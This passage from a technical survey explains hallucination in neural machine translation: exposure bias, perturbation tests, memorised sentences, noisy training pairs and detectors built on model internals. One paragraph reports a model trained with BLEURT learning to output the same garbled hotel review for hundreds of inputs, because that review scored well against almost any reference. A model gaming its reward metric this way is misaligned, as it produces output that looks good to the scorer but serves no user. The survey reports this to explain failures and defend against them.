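The source contribution to the first token is always 1, because there is no prefix yet. In English–French Transformers, it then fell as the translation grew, with a large drop at the end-of-sentence token. Voita and colleagues saw this decline with reference translations too, so the decline alone is not a sign of hallucination. They suggest that as the prefix grows, it becomes clearer which source words to use but harder to maintain fluency.

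They then made the decoder continue the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source contribution dropped sharply at every position they tested, even when the random prefix was only one token long. The remaining contribution was also spread more evenly over the source tokens.

A model with minimum risk training kept the highest source contribution when given random prefixes. A simpler method, replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during ordinary training, also raised the source contribution, while doing the same to source words lowered it. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, generally relied more on the source. These results support the idea that exposure bias makes a decoder rely on its prefix, but the researchers measured contributions and did not count hallucinations.

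### A loss that narrows the model's focus

Tang and colleagues tried to change how the model uses the source. They estimated each source token's importance from how strongly the prediction responds to changes in it. They then measured how evenly importance was spread over the source using entropy, which is higher when more tokens share the importance. In their Romanian–English model, importance was spread more evenly in bad translations than in good ones. Average entropy was 3.91 for translations with very low human ratings, which they treated as hallucinated, and 3.51 for highly rated ones.

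They added this entropy to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\text{source importance})$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the entropy at each step, averaged over the sentence and weighted by λ = 5. The entropy term pushes the model to base each word on a few source tokens, but it does not directly raise the source's share relative to the prefix.

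Tang and colleagues trained the model further with this loss and compared it with a copy that received the same further training with the ordinary loss. They had no reference translations, so they used Google Translate to turn the English output back into Romanian and measured the BLEU overlap between the result and the original source. The score was 38.25 with the new loss and 28.90 with the ordinary loss. On the sentences they had treated as hallucinated, the scores were 24.46 and 10.71.

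That is a large improvement, but it is not clear how much of it came from fewer hallucinations. The score also rose from 35.29 to 44.90 on sentences that the original model had translated well. Translating back favours literal output, and nobody counted the remaining hallucinations.

### Cause or symptom

If a low source contribution explains hallucination, actual hallucinations should have one. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, using the same method as Voita and colleagues. They altered English sentences with misspellings, extra capitals or an inserted token, and had a Transformer translate both versions into Chinese. They collected 2,200 cases in which the translation of the original sentence was reasonable and the translation of the altered one had almost nothing in common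 with it. In one case, a misspelled passage about the group Republicans Abroad became a notice about administrators' right to delete comments.

The source contribution was about 0.1 higher in these hallucinations than in the normal translations. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier result differed because random prefixes are unlike anything a model generates. Their comparison is also limited, because it covers only hallucinations under perturbation in one language pair and relies on an automatic rule to identify them.

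Xu and colleagues found that in a normal translation, the source tokens with the most influence changed as the decoder moved through the sentence. In a hallucination, the same few tokens, often near the start of the source, kept most of the influence from one step to the next. This static pattern also helped identify natural hallucinations.

This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that hallucinations draw on the source too evenly, but both can be true. A good translation may focus on one or two source tokens at each step and still use the whole sentence by the end. A hallucination may draw loosely on the same few tokens throughout, so that each step is less focused but the output as a whole uses less of the source. Differences in models or methods could also explain the conflict.

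Almost all the outputs that Guerreiro and colleagues picked out for heavy attention to the source's end-of-sentence token were correct translations. Such attention is another supposed sign that a decoder is ignoring its input, since the token carries little meaning.

The results for LLMs are also mixed. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, gave models with 7 billion parameters prompts containing five example translations. Tower, a version of Llama 2 with extra training for translation, sometimes copied the translation from one of the examples. Source contribution was very low in these cases, which made it a good sign of hallucination. For the original Llama 2, whose hallucinations were usually not copies, source contribution detected hallucinations hardly better than chance.

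A low source contribution accompanies some hallucinations but not others, and no experiment has shown that it causes them. Voita and colleagues showed that an unrelated prefix lowers source contribution, so a low value can result from errors the decoder has already made. Minimum risk training raises source contribution and reduces hallucinations, but different studies measured these two effects on different systems, and the training changes much else in the network.

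### What exposure bias leaves unexplained

Minimum risk training avoids exposure bias by design, but at beam size 4 it removed only about a fifth of the hallucinations in Wang and Sennrich's experiments. The remaining 26% hallucination rate may partly reflect behaviour learned in ordinary training that the later minimum risk training did not undo. Even so, the reduction is small if exposure bias is supposed to be a main cause.

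Errors in the prefix may also do less lasting harm than the theory implies. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested language models that continue a text and found that they could often recover from a distorted prefix. The mismatch between training and use lowered quality only to a limited extent, and the loss did not grow as the prefix got longer. A translation model could behave differently, since its output must also match a source.

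Why minimum risk training helps is also uncertain. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) proved that the commonly used sampled version does not minimise the expected penalty. In their simulations of a related method, which rewards a model for good output, the most likely words tended to become more likely even when every word earned the same reward. A correct word that the model initially ranked below fourth place barely gained probability after a million steps. If this holds for full systems, such training can mostly correct output that is already nearly right, but a translation detached from its source is usually far from correct.

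Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the rewards do matter under domain shift. They adapted a German–English news translator to TED talks. Giving every output the same reward left BLEU at 20.35, while minimum risk training raised it to 27.08. But their rewards came from comparing outputs with human translations of TED talks, so their model received information about the new domain, which Wang and Sennrich's model did not. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also did not count hallucinations.

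Other evidence, such as the probing experiment of Yan and colleagues, suggests that the problem starts before the decoder writes anything. Results from the languages that LLMs handle worst are consistent with this. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined translations into English and found many hallucinations from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. The output for the whole domain of conversational medical text was often hallucinated. A few hallucinations were built around a single key word from the source. A model that recognises only one source word has little to follow, however it learned to treat its own prefix. Guerreiro and colleagues found their examples in clean text of the kind the model had trained on, so systems can also hallucinate on familiar text.

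Minimum risk training can even create output detached from the source if the penalty is badly chosen. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it to train an English–German Transformer with BLEURT, a neural network that scores a translation against a reference. The model learned to produce a garbled hotel review praising the location and helpful staff, because BLEURT gave it a high score against almost any reference, including "123". On a test set of 3,003 sentences, the model produced this exact review for 689 inputs and a nearly identical one for another 386. The researchers think the model could easily produce such sentences for any source because its original training data contained many similar hotel reviews.

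## Memorised sentences and mismatched training pairs

A model can default to a stock hotel review only if its training data contained such reviews. Researchers have looked for the origin of hallucinations in the training data by testing whether models fail most easily on sentences they memorised. They have also added wrong translations to the data to see what the model then produces.

### One extra word

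Agarwal and colleagues found that a single extra token in the source could turn a reasonable translation into an unrelated one. They kept the German test sentences that their system translated acceptably into English, then inserted a token at the start, at the end, just before the last token or somewhere in the middle. They used punctuation marks, the 100 most common tokens, the 100 rarest and 100 chosen at random from the rest. They counted a hallucination when the new translation shared almost no words with the old one.

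*Hallucination*, an online summary of the study, describes the main system as a small version of GNMT, Google's translation system at the time. GNMT was a recurrent network, a design older than the Transformer that reads tokens in order and carries its state forward. This version had one bidirectional encoder layer, two decoder layers and attention. The researchers could break 73% of the sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. They tried many different insertions on each sentence, so these figures are far higher than the chance that any one extra word does harm.

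Beam search reduced hallucinations here, whereas Wang and Sennrich found that wider beams produced more of them on unfamiliar text. One possible reason is that an inserted word disrupts only the first step or two, and beam search still has a better beginning among its candidates. A larger subword vocabulary also reduced hallucinations. A very small two-layer Transformer hallucinated 15% of the time on average, although it translated slightly worse than the recurrent systems.

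The most effective remedy was data augmentation, here adding an altered copy of every training sentence. Standard ways of preventing overfitting, such as switching off random units during training or penalising large weights, were less effective. Augmentation protected the system mainly against the types of token and the positions that appeared in the altered copies. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* lists this as a general disadvantage of the method, because developers need to know which hallucinations to expect.

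Agarwal and colleagues also suspected that the decoder was unstable, meaning that a small disturbance grew as it generated the translation. They replaced its units with a kind that cannot behave chaotically, but hallucinations became significantly more common.

### The test step by step

Raunak and colleagues simplified the test. They inserted whole words, not subwords, and only at the start of the sentence, which the earlier study had found to be the most reliable place. They used 30 words drawn at random from the 100 most common. For each sentence, the procedure is:

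1. Translate the source and compare the output with the reference. Continue only if the adjusted BLEU score is above 0.09.
2. Put one of the 30 words in front of the source and translate it again.
3. Compare the new output with the first output. If the adjusted BLEU score is below 0.01, count a hallucination.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining words.

Adjusted BLEU counts only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and here it runs from 0 to 1. Sánchez-Cartagena, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, give their weights as 0.8 and 0.2, while *Hallucination* gives 1.0 and 0.8. With the first set of weights, the score is

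$$\text{score}=\text{BP}\times p_1^{\,0.8}\times p_2^{\,0.2}$$

where p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the comparison text, p₂ is the same share for word pairs, and BP is a penalty for output that is too short.

One of their German sentences has the reference translation "that is an undesirable situation, we do not want that situation in the future." A model translated it as "this is an unpleasant situation that we're trying to avoid in the future." If punctuation marks count as tokens and "we're" counts as two, 9 of the output's 15 tokens and 4 of its 14 pairs of adjacent tokens also occur in the reference. The length penalty is about 0.94, so the score is 0.94 × 0.6^0.8 × 0.286^0.2, or about 0.48, and the sentence passes the first step.

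Now suppose putting "und" ("and") in front changed the output to "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." This output shares "the", "that", "this" and the full stop with the first one, but no word pairs. Since p₂ is zero, the score is zero, and the sentence counts as a hallucination.

A single shared pair of neighbouring words would have lifted the score far above 0.01, so in its plain form the test effectively checks whether the two translations share any such pair. That is a strict standard for long sentences, but a good paraphrase of a short sentence could fail it.

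### Sentences learned by heart

Raunak and colleagues proposed that the sentences most likely to cause hallucinations when slightly altered are those the model has memorised. They drew on Vitaly Feldman's theory that when data contain many rare kinds of example, a learning program may have to memorise some of them to do well, because it sees too few of each kind to learn a general rule.

To measure memorisation, they compared models that had trained on a sentence pair with models that had not:

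$$\text{mem}(i)=\mathbb{E}\big[M(h,i)\mid i\in S_h\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[M(h,i)\mid i\notin S_h\big]$$

A sentence pair's memorisation value is the average overlap between translation and reference for models trained with the pair, minus the average for models trained without it. A value near 0 means the models could translate the sentence about equally well without having seen it.

They trained ten Transformers, each on a random 101,000 of the 160,000 German–English pairs in a collection of TED talks, so a typical pair was in the training data of about six models. They measured overlap with chrF. The pair "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" and "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" had a value of 0.94, because models that had seen it reproduced it almost perfectly and the others got almost nothing right. A sentence about having the same brain and the same EEG had a value of 0.

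The researchers then ran the perturbation test on the 100 most memorised sentences and on 100 random sentences from the rest. They did this three times, using a different overlap measure to calculate the memorisation value each time. The table gives the number of sentences that produced a hallucination at least once, with the number of insertions that caused one in brackets.

| Overlap measure | Memorised sentences | Random sentences |
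|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 (431) | 1 (1) |
| BLEU | 42 (180) | 2 (2) |
| Exact match | 8 (30) | 4 (5) |

The gap shrinks as the measure gets coarser. Because chrF gives credit for partial matches, it can rank sentences finely by how much seeing them in training helped. Exact match scores each translation 1 or 0, so many sentences tie, and a translation that is one word off scores 0. The hundred sentences selected using exact match are probably a poorer selection of memorised ones. Its result of 8 against 4 could easily be chance, so the evidence for the link comes from chrF and BLEU. With BLEU, the number of hallucinations also rose steadily as the researchers restricted the sample to sentences with higher memorisation values.

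In the decoder's last layer, cross-attention was also concentrated on fewer source tokens for the memorised sentences, with an average entropy of 1.85 against 2.70 for the random sentences. More of it went to the last source token (0.35 against 0.25). Earlier studies had found similar patterns in hallucinated translations. A model may need only a few cues from a memorised sentence to reproduce its translation, so an extra word at the start could disrupt those cues and leave the model with little other information to use. The experiment did not test this explanation.

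The most memorised sentences may also be fragile because they are unlike ordinary sentences, rather than because they were memorised. Many are peculiar, such as sums, lists of numbers and the same command repeated three times. Their oddness would also explain why models that haven't seen them translate them badly. Raunak and colleagues noticed the odd syntax but left measuring it to later work. All 200 sentences in each comparison came from the training data, so the results don't show how often models would fail on new sentences.

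### Four ways to mismatch a pair

Some sentence pairs in the TED collection were mismatched. In one, the German for "and we had no idea where he was" was paired with the English "it looks like the technological problem is solved." Collections from the web are prone to such errors because programs match the sentences automatically.

Raunak and colleagues suspected that different patterns of mismatched pairs cause different natural hallucinations. For each of four patterns, they added about 21,000 mismatched pairs to the 160,000 existing training pairs, roughly 12% of the total, and trained a new model. They had each model translate the same 21 German sentences from a larger general collection, including the one about the unpleasant situation, and checked the output by hand.

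| Added pairs | Output for the 21 sentences | The "unpleasant situation" | BLEU on the usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | Translated correctly | 33.65 |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different target | 7 hallucinations, none oscillatory | "the us, in particular, is not alone" | 33.75 |
| 21 targets, each with 1,000 different sources | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copied from the training data | The football player's victory | 33.26 |
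| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different targets | 16 oscillatory hallucinations | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades", and so on | 34.03 |
| 21 pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The wrong target from training every time | "that is what she said" | 33.89 |

Repeating a target sentence in the training data led the model to produce output unrelated to the source. If the same English sentence is paired with a thousand unrelated German ones, the decoder learns to produce it regardless of the source. None of the 21 German test sentences appeared in the training data, but for 8 of them the model reproduced a training sentence word for word.

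Repeating a source sentence with different translations produced oscillation. No single translation fits a sentence paired with a thousand different ones, so the model probably learns little more than which words are common in English. A decoder that keeps choosing common words can easily repeat itself. Only 19% of the possible word pairs in this model's output were distinct, compared with about 93% for the model without added noise. However, both here and in the case of the repeated pairs, the 21 test sentences were the same ones that the model had seen with wrong translations in training.

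Repeated sources also caused oscillation in models trained from English into German, in 10 of the 21 outputs. All-different pairs produced only 3 hallucinations and repeated targets only 2, so the evidence on detached output is weaker. Repeating 21 sentences a thousand times each is also an extreme kind of noise. The experiment shows that such patterns can cause these failures, but not how many hallucinations in real systems they account for.

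BLEU on the usual test set barely reflected the damage, and the model that oscillated most had the highest score of the five. On the 21 sentences, BLEU against the correct translations fell from 20.6 to about 13 for the all-different pairs and the repeated targets, and to below 1 for the repeated sources and the repeated pairs.

### Passing the errors on

Developers often train translation models on the output of other translation models, which can spread hallucinations. In back-translation, a model translates ordinary target-language text into the source language, and each result becomes the source side of a new training pair. In distillation, a new model learns from an existing model's translations of the training sentences.

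Raunak and colleagues wrote a program to estimate how many hallucinations these methods add. It first selects the 1% of translations least similar in meaning to their sources, as measured by LASER, a multilingual network. It then flags any of these that the model produced for several different sources, or that repeat a four-word phrase much more than the source does.

For distillation, the German–English models re-translated the original training sentences. The program flagged 41 of the 160,000 original pairs, and 120 after a model trained without added noise had re-translated them. The count rose to 688 with the model trained on repeated targets, but stayed between 119 and 136 with the other three noisy models.

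For back-translation, the models translated a million English sentences into German. The program flagged 7,280 outputs from the model trained with repeated targets and 5,009 from the one trained with all-different pairs, but only 12 from the one trained with repeated pairs and 3 from the one trained with repeated sources. The low count for repeated sources does not mean that model rarely hallucinates, because the program catches very few oscillatory outputs, which rarely fall in the least similar 1%.

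These are automatic estimates, and there is no back-translation figure for a clean model to compare them with. The researchers also did not train new models on the output, so they showed that hallucinations can enter the next round of training data, but not that the next model hallucinates more.

### Pairs that almost match

A pair can also be right except for a word or phrase. Briakou and Carpuat (2021), in *Beyond Noise*, studied such pairs in WikiMatrix, a collection of sentences that a program matched across language versions of Wikipedia. About 40% of a random sample of its French–English pairs contained small differences in meaning.

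They started with pairs that a classifier had judged equivalent and damaged a growing share of them in one of three ways: replacing words with more general or more specific ones, replacing a phrase, or deleting part of a sentence. Damaging up to 20% of the pairs lowered BLEU from 30.9 by at most 0.4 points. Damaging all of them lowered it to between 25.2 and 27.5.

The damaged data also made the models more likely to get stuck in repetitive loops. One produced "I've never studied sculpture, engineering and architecture, and the engineering and architecture." Replacing phrases and deleting parts of sentences caused more loops than replacing words, although replacing words lowered BLEU more. With real mismatches from WikiMatrix, loops became almost twice as frequent when the imperfect pairs made up 55% of the training data. The models' confidence in their own output also fell. Briakou and Carpuat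 counted repetition automatically but did not count detached hallucinations.

### Filtering the training data

The obvious remedy is to remove bad pairs before training. WikiMatrix contains 6.56 million French–English pairs. Simple rules, such as discarding sentences that are very short or mostly numbers, leave 2.44 million, and the recommended LASER threshold leaves 1.25 million. Briakou and Carpuat's classifier, which looks for small differences in meaning, leaves 0.75 million.

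Of the two models compared, the one trained on the smallest set scored higher and repeated itself less often. It scored 32.9 BLEU into English and 33.5 into French, while the model trained on the 1.25 million pairs scored 31.8 and 32.2. Removing 40% of the data therefore improved the translations, at least on the TED talks used for testing.

Other filters detect larger mismatches. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* describes one that uses two translation models trained on clean data to score how improbable each pair is. Raunak and colleagues also recommend filtering, but did not test a filter. Their clean model hallucinated on none of the 21 sentences, the same result they would have got with a filter that removed all the noise they had added.

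Filtering out a pair because one phrase is wrong may also discard useful words, so Briakou and Carpuat also tried keeping the imperfect pairs and labelling each token as equivalent or divergent. When the model translates new text, every source token carries the "equivalent" label. With 1.68 million pairs, more than half of them imperfect, labelling raised BLEU from 31.4 to 32.6 into English and from 29.5 to 31.6 into French. The labelled models were still slightly worse than the strictly filtered one on TED talks, but they beat it by about one point on medical text. In some settings they also produced half as many repetitive outputs as the filtered model. The labels helped even though the classifier that assigned them made many mistakes.

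Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues deliberately added bad English and German to their training data. They trained small systems on TED talks and made extra copies of the training pairs in which they systematically scrambled the target sentence. One copy reversed the word order, so the model had to produce ". pyramid the breaking of ways other 's There". Another replaced matching words on both sides with random dictionary entries, giving "There 's arming cold of breaking chess specialties." A third rearranged the target words to follow the order of the source.

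In such sentences, the words already written don't predict the next one well, so the decoder has to rely on the source. A special token in front of each source sentence marks which kind of output to produce. The researchers finish by training the model only on normal pairs, which keeps it from scrambling its ordinary translations.

The source contribution rose in all six translation directions they tested. The models also translated unfamiliar text better. From English into German, BLEU rose from 3.0 to 13.2 on software texts and from 9.5 to 15.9 on medical texts. To compare hallucinations, the researchers counted each system's outputs that scored below 10 out of 100 on an adjusted BLEU when the other system scored at least 20 points higher. By this measure, their models hallucinated less than ordinary ones on unfamiliar text in both directions. But the measure doesn't distinguish hallucinations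 from other very bad translations, and a large improvement in BLEU would reduce the count in any case.

### How easily larger systems break

Raunak and colleagues trained their 42-million-parameter models on TED talks alone. They expect their results to apply to larger systems, since web collections of any size contain rare sentences and mismatched pairs. It is plausible that larger systems hallucinate for the same reasons, but they may not do so at the same rates.

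Xu and colleagues altered 50,000 training sentences to collect 2,200 English–Chinese hallucinations from a Transformer trained on 18 million pairs. Inserting a random token at the start caused 1,307 of them, misspellings 623 and extra capitals 270. Insertion caused hallucinations in under 3% of the sentences, although the 50,000 include some that the model had already translated too badly to count. Xu and colleagues also made fewer attempts on each sentence than researchers had in the earlier tests.

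Shi, Grissom and Trinh, in *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, deleted parts of the source instead of adding to it. They trained Transformers that read one character at a time on 1 million or 10 million pairs of United Nations documents in English and Chinese. They took sentences that the models translated well and deleted each character in turn, then each word. A program picked out the altered sentences whose translations had collapsed, and the researchers sorted these by hand.

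In one case, removing the first letter of "Maternal breastfeeding" produced a Chinese translation about raising funds for UN peacekeeping. Across the four models, such unrelated translations occurred in only 4 of about 70,000 character deletions and 22 of about 22,600 word deletions. When missing content and untranslated output are also counted, the rate of severe errors ranged from 0.007% to 0.32%.

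Models trained on more data had a lower rate of severe errors in every comparison. Unrelated output did not always become rarer. When words were deleted from the input, the Chinese–English model's unrelated translations rose from 6 to 9 with more training data, though with so few cases the difference means little. The low rates were also measured on familiar text that the models already translated well, where a system should be most stable.

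### Provoked and natural failures

Hallucinations caused by perturbing the input may differ greatly from those that occur naturally. Xu and colleagues tested this by training a small classifier on about 1,000 translations from their perturbation experiments, roughly half of them hallucinated. Its only inputs were how the source contribution was spread over the source tokens and how it changed from step to step. They then applied the classifier to translations of unperturbed text from TED talks and EU law, which three annotators had labelled.

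The classifier ranked a detached hallucination above another translation 91% of the time for German–English and 97% of the time for English–Chinese, where guessing would give 50%. Since it had learned only from provoked failures, provoked and natural hallucinations must have something in common inside the network. But the researchers had chosen most of the natural examples because they looked suspicious, and all of them came from text unlike the training data, so the result may not hold for hallucinations on familiar text.

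The classifier also missed some natural hallucinations in which the model had mistranslated a long run of rare or unseen words. In one, the source was a German legal clause in capital letters about the condition of goods sent for exhibition, and the English output ended "in which you will be exclusive". This kind of failure starts with words the model never learned, so putting a common word in front of a sentence the model already translates well does not reproduce it.

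## Detectors that read the translating model

A user who needs a translation has no reference to compare it with, so BLEU and chrF can't detect a hallucination as it happens. Several detectors instead use numbers that the translation model computes as it translates, such as its probabilities and attention weights. These detectors need no second model, and most add little computation.

### Scoring a detector

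A detector gives each translation a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold its operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more sound translations. The ROC curve plots this trade-off for every threshold, and researchers usually report two numbers based on it.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen translation that isn't a hallucination. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. The other figure, the false positive rate, is the share of non-hallucinated translations that the detector flags by mistake when its threshold is low enough to catch 90% of the hallucinations.

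Suppose a detector ranks ten translations from most to least suspicious, and three of them are hallucinations (H):

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | H | – | H | – | – | H | – | – | – | – |

Three hallucinations and seven other translations make 21 pairs. The first hallucination ranks above all seven of the others, the second above six and the third above four, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 81%. To catch at least 90% of the hallucinations, the detector has to catch all three, and it then also flags three of the seven other translations, a false positive rate of 43%. If the third hallucination were ranked last, the AUROC would fall to 62% and the false positive rate would rise to 100%, so a few hard cases can greatly increase the false positive rate.

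A detector's usefulness depends on how common hallucinations are, which neither figure reflects. If one translation in 1,000 is a hallucination, a false positive rate of 5% produces more than 50 false alarms for every hallucination caught.

### The German–English corpus

Much of the evidence on natural hallucinations comes from the German–English corpus of Guerreiro and colleagues. They trained a Transformer with 77 million parameters on two thirds of 5.8 million sentence pairs, then had it translate sentences from the remaining third. Filtering out badly matched pairs left about 1.3 million sentences.

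Reading translations at random would have turned up very few hallucinations, so the researchers used ten detection methods and quality scores to pick candidates. For each one, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and sampled another 250 from roughly the worst 0.4%. The methods often picked the same ones, and the final corpus has 3,415 translations.

Two professional translators labelled the translations after passing a test and attending three hours of training. Both labelled the same 400 translations to check their agreement. Their kappa was 0.89 for fully detached hallucinations and 0.86 for oscillatory ones but only 0.45 for strongly detached ones, so scores for that type are based on less certain labels.

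The translators judged 2,048 of the translations correct. Another 1,073 had errors short of hallucination, and 294 were hallucinations (118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory). Later papers give different totals. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) count 323 hallucinations and 1,044 other errors. The sum is the same, so 29 translations have moved from other errors to hallucinations. A translation can have several labels, such as hallucination and wrong name, and Dale and colleagues always use the most severe one. The original count probably put some of these translations under their milder label.

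### Confidence and the rules it beat

The simplest internal signal is Seq-Logprob, the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote:

$$\text{Seq-Logprob}=\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{T}$$

T is the number of tokens in the translation y. The closer the result is to zero, the more confident the model was. Without the division by T, long translations would look suspicious just for being long.

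Guerreiro and colleagues found that Seq-Logprob caught more hallucinations than any other method that needed no reference, including rules designed to detect them. It did about as well as COMET, which uses a reference. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) later reported Seq-Logprob's AUROC on the same corpus as 95.6% for fully detached hallucinations, 80.2% for strongly detached ones and 71.1% for oscillatory ones.

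The two rules that Raunak and colleagues had used to flag hallucinations did much worse. The repetition rule flagged a translation if its quality score was in the lowest 1% and its most repeated four-word phrase occurred at least two more times than the most repeated four-word phrase in the source. It raised no false alarms but caught only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. For example, the rule misses the output "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia" because no four-word phrase in it occurs more than twice.

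The rule that flags identical output for different source sentences picked out 47 translations in the corpus, of which 10 were hallucinations and 18 were correct. The rule can flag correct translations because different German sentences can have the same good English translation.

Quality estimation also did badly. COMET-QE, a network that scores a translation against its source without a reference translation, missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations, although it was good at finding oscillation. The researchers suspect that the human-rated translations used to train such networks included too few very bad ones. A later version, trained on data with many hallucinations, raised the AUROC from 70.2% to 87.0%, which supports this explanation. Using COMET-QE to double-check Seq-Logprob did more harm than good, because it discarded nearly 80% of the hallucinations that Seq-Logprob had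 found.

Seq-Logprob averages over all tokens, so it can obscure an improbable start. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.01 and every later one 0.8. A translation of four tokens then scores −1.32, but one of twenty tokens scores −0.44, much closer to the −0.22 it would get if every token had a probability of 0.8. Wang and Sennrich found a similar pattern on unfamiliar text, where a sentence unrelated to the source was improbable only in its first few words.

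In tests by Xu and colleagues, the model's probability did not help detect hallucinations. Its AUROC was 49.8% for English–Chinese talks and 37.7% for German–English legal text, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Faithful translations with rare words got low probabilities, while some hallucinations made of common words got high ones. Both test sets were far from the models' training data, whereas the corpus used by Guerreiro and colleagues resembles its model's training data. Low confidence may be a good warning only on text where the model is normally confident.

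### Disagreement between repeated translations

Dropout normally switches off random units only during training, to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during translation, so the same source can produce a different translation each time.

Guerreiro and colleagues generated ten translations h₁ to h₁₀ in this way and compared each with the original output y:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{SIM}(h_i,y),\qquad N=10$$

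SIM is METEOR, a score of word overlap. A low average means small changes to the network changed the translation a lot. Most hallucinations were unstable in this way, so the method detects them fairly well, though not as well as Seq-Logprob. It detected hallucinations much better than milder errors.

The method needs ten extra translations for every sentence. It is also likely to miss hallucinations the model has learned so well that it produces them every time. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to replace with a better translation using this method, which fits this concern.

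### Attention on a few tokens

Heavy attention to the source's end-of-sentence token is a poor warning sign of hallucination, since it mostly occurs in correct translations. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, where they found that the value vectors of this token and the final punctuation mark are almost zero, so attending to them adds almost nothing. In nearly every decoder layer, the more attention went to the end-of-sentence token, the more information came from the words already written. A decoder may need to rely on those words in any good translation, for example to finish a word it has begun.

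A more successful measure, which a team at Naver Labs proposed in 2019, counts the source tokens that the decoder neglects:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Omega_{tj}<0.2\Big]$$

Here n and m are the numbers of source and output tokens, and Ω_tj is the attention weight on source token j when the decoder writes output token t. The weights are averages over the parallel attention units in the last decoder layer. The bracket equals 1 if a source token's total attention weight is below 0.2 and 0 otherwise.

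Suppose a five-token source produces a three-token output, and at each step the decoder puts 5% of its attention on each of the first four source tokens and 80% on the last. The first four each receive a total of 0.15, so the measure counts 80% of the source as ignored. If the same pattern continued for ten output tokens, each total would be 0.5 and none of the source would count as ignored.

This dependence on length could explain why the measure was the best at finding translations that omit part of the source, which are short, and why its AUROC was only 59.5% for oscillatory hallucinations, which are often long. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend Seq-Logprob instead, because it also caught the great majority of the hallucinations that this measure found.

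### How far attention is from normal

Guerreiro and colleagues replaced the fixed cut-off with a distance. They averaged the attention weights over all output tokens, which gives each source token a share π_j. Optimal transport then measures how much work it takes to turn one set of shares into another, like reshaping one pile of earth into another.

Their first detector compares the shares with perfectly even attention. Every move costs the same, so the distance is simply the amount that has to move:

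$$W(\pi,u)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\pi_j-\frac{1}{n}\right|$$

In the five-token example, even attention would give each token 0.2. The distance is (4 × 0.15 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6, regardless of the output's length.

Good translations don't spread their attention perfectly evenly either, so the second detector compares a translation with good ones by the same model. It uses a store of attention patterns from the 250,000 held-out translations that COMET rated highest, and works in four steps:

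1. Keep the stored patterns whose translations are within 10% of the new one in length.
2. If more than 1,000 remain, choose 1,000 at random.
3. Measure the distance from the new pattern to each of them, this time counting how far along the sentence the attention has to move.
4. Average the four smallest distances.

A sound translation therefore needs to resemble only a few of the stored patterns. The combined detector uses the first distance when it exceeds that of 99.9% of the held-out translations, and the second distance otherwise.

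The table gives each detector's AUROC on the German–English corpus and, in brackets, its false positive rate when it catches 90% of hallucinations. The last row is for ALTI+, a measure of source contribution explained below.

| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 83.4 (59.0) | 95.6 (4.6) | 80.2 (65.4) | 71.1 (73.0) |
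| Ignored source tokens | 79.4 (72.8) | 95.8 (8.5) | 77.4 (76.7) | 59.5 (81.2) |
| Distance from even attention | 80.4 (72.2) | 96.4 (3.3) | 72.2 (88.3) | 69.8 (78.8) |
| Distance from good translations | 84.2 (48.2) | 88.2 (36.6) | 77.6 (64.0) | 87.8 (40.0) |
| Combined distance | 87.2 (47.6) | 96.6 (3.6) | 78.9 (64.6) | 85.7 (41.4) |
| ALTI+ | 84.3 (66.3) | 98.2 (2.2) | 73.8 (89.4) | 71.4 (76.7) |

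Most of the gain over Seq-Logprob comes from detecting oscillatory hallucinations, which are outputs that keep repeating themselves. Matching translations by length helps detect them because they are too long for their sources. Without length matching, the second detector's false positive rate rose from 48% to 57%.

Even the combined detector flagged nearly half of the other translations when set to catch 90% of the hallucinations. At least one method had already marked those other translations as suspicious, so the false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary output.

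The combined detector misses exact copies of the source, because a model that copies attends to each source word in turn, as it would in a good translation. A simple comparison of the output with the source would find these copies. The detector also misses outputs that are only slightly detached from the source and mild repetition such as "unmistakable in design and design", which a reader might not call a hallucination.

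### Source contribution with ALTI+

ALTI+, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, measures source contribution in a different way from the relevance method of Voita and colleagues, and takes less computing. Each attention block in a Transformer turns its inputs into a new vector, which the method rewrites as a sum with one part for each input, plus a constant. An input counts for more the closer its part is to the whole:

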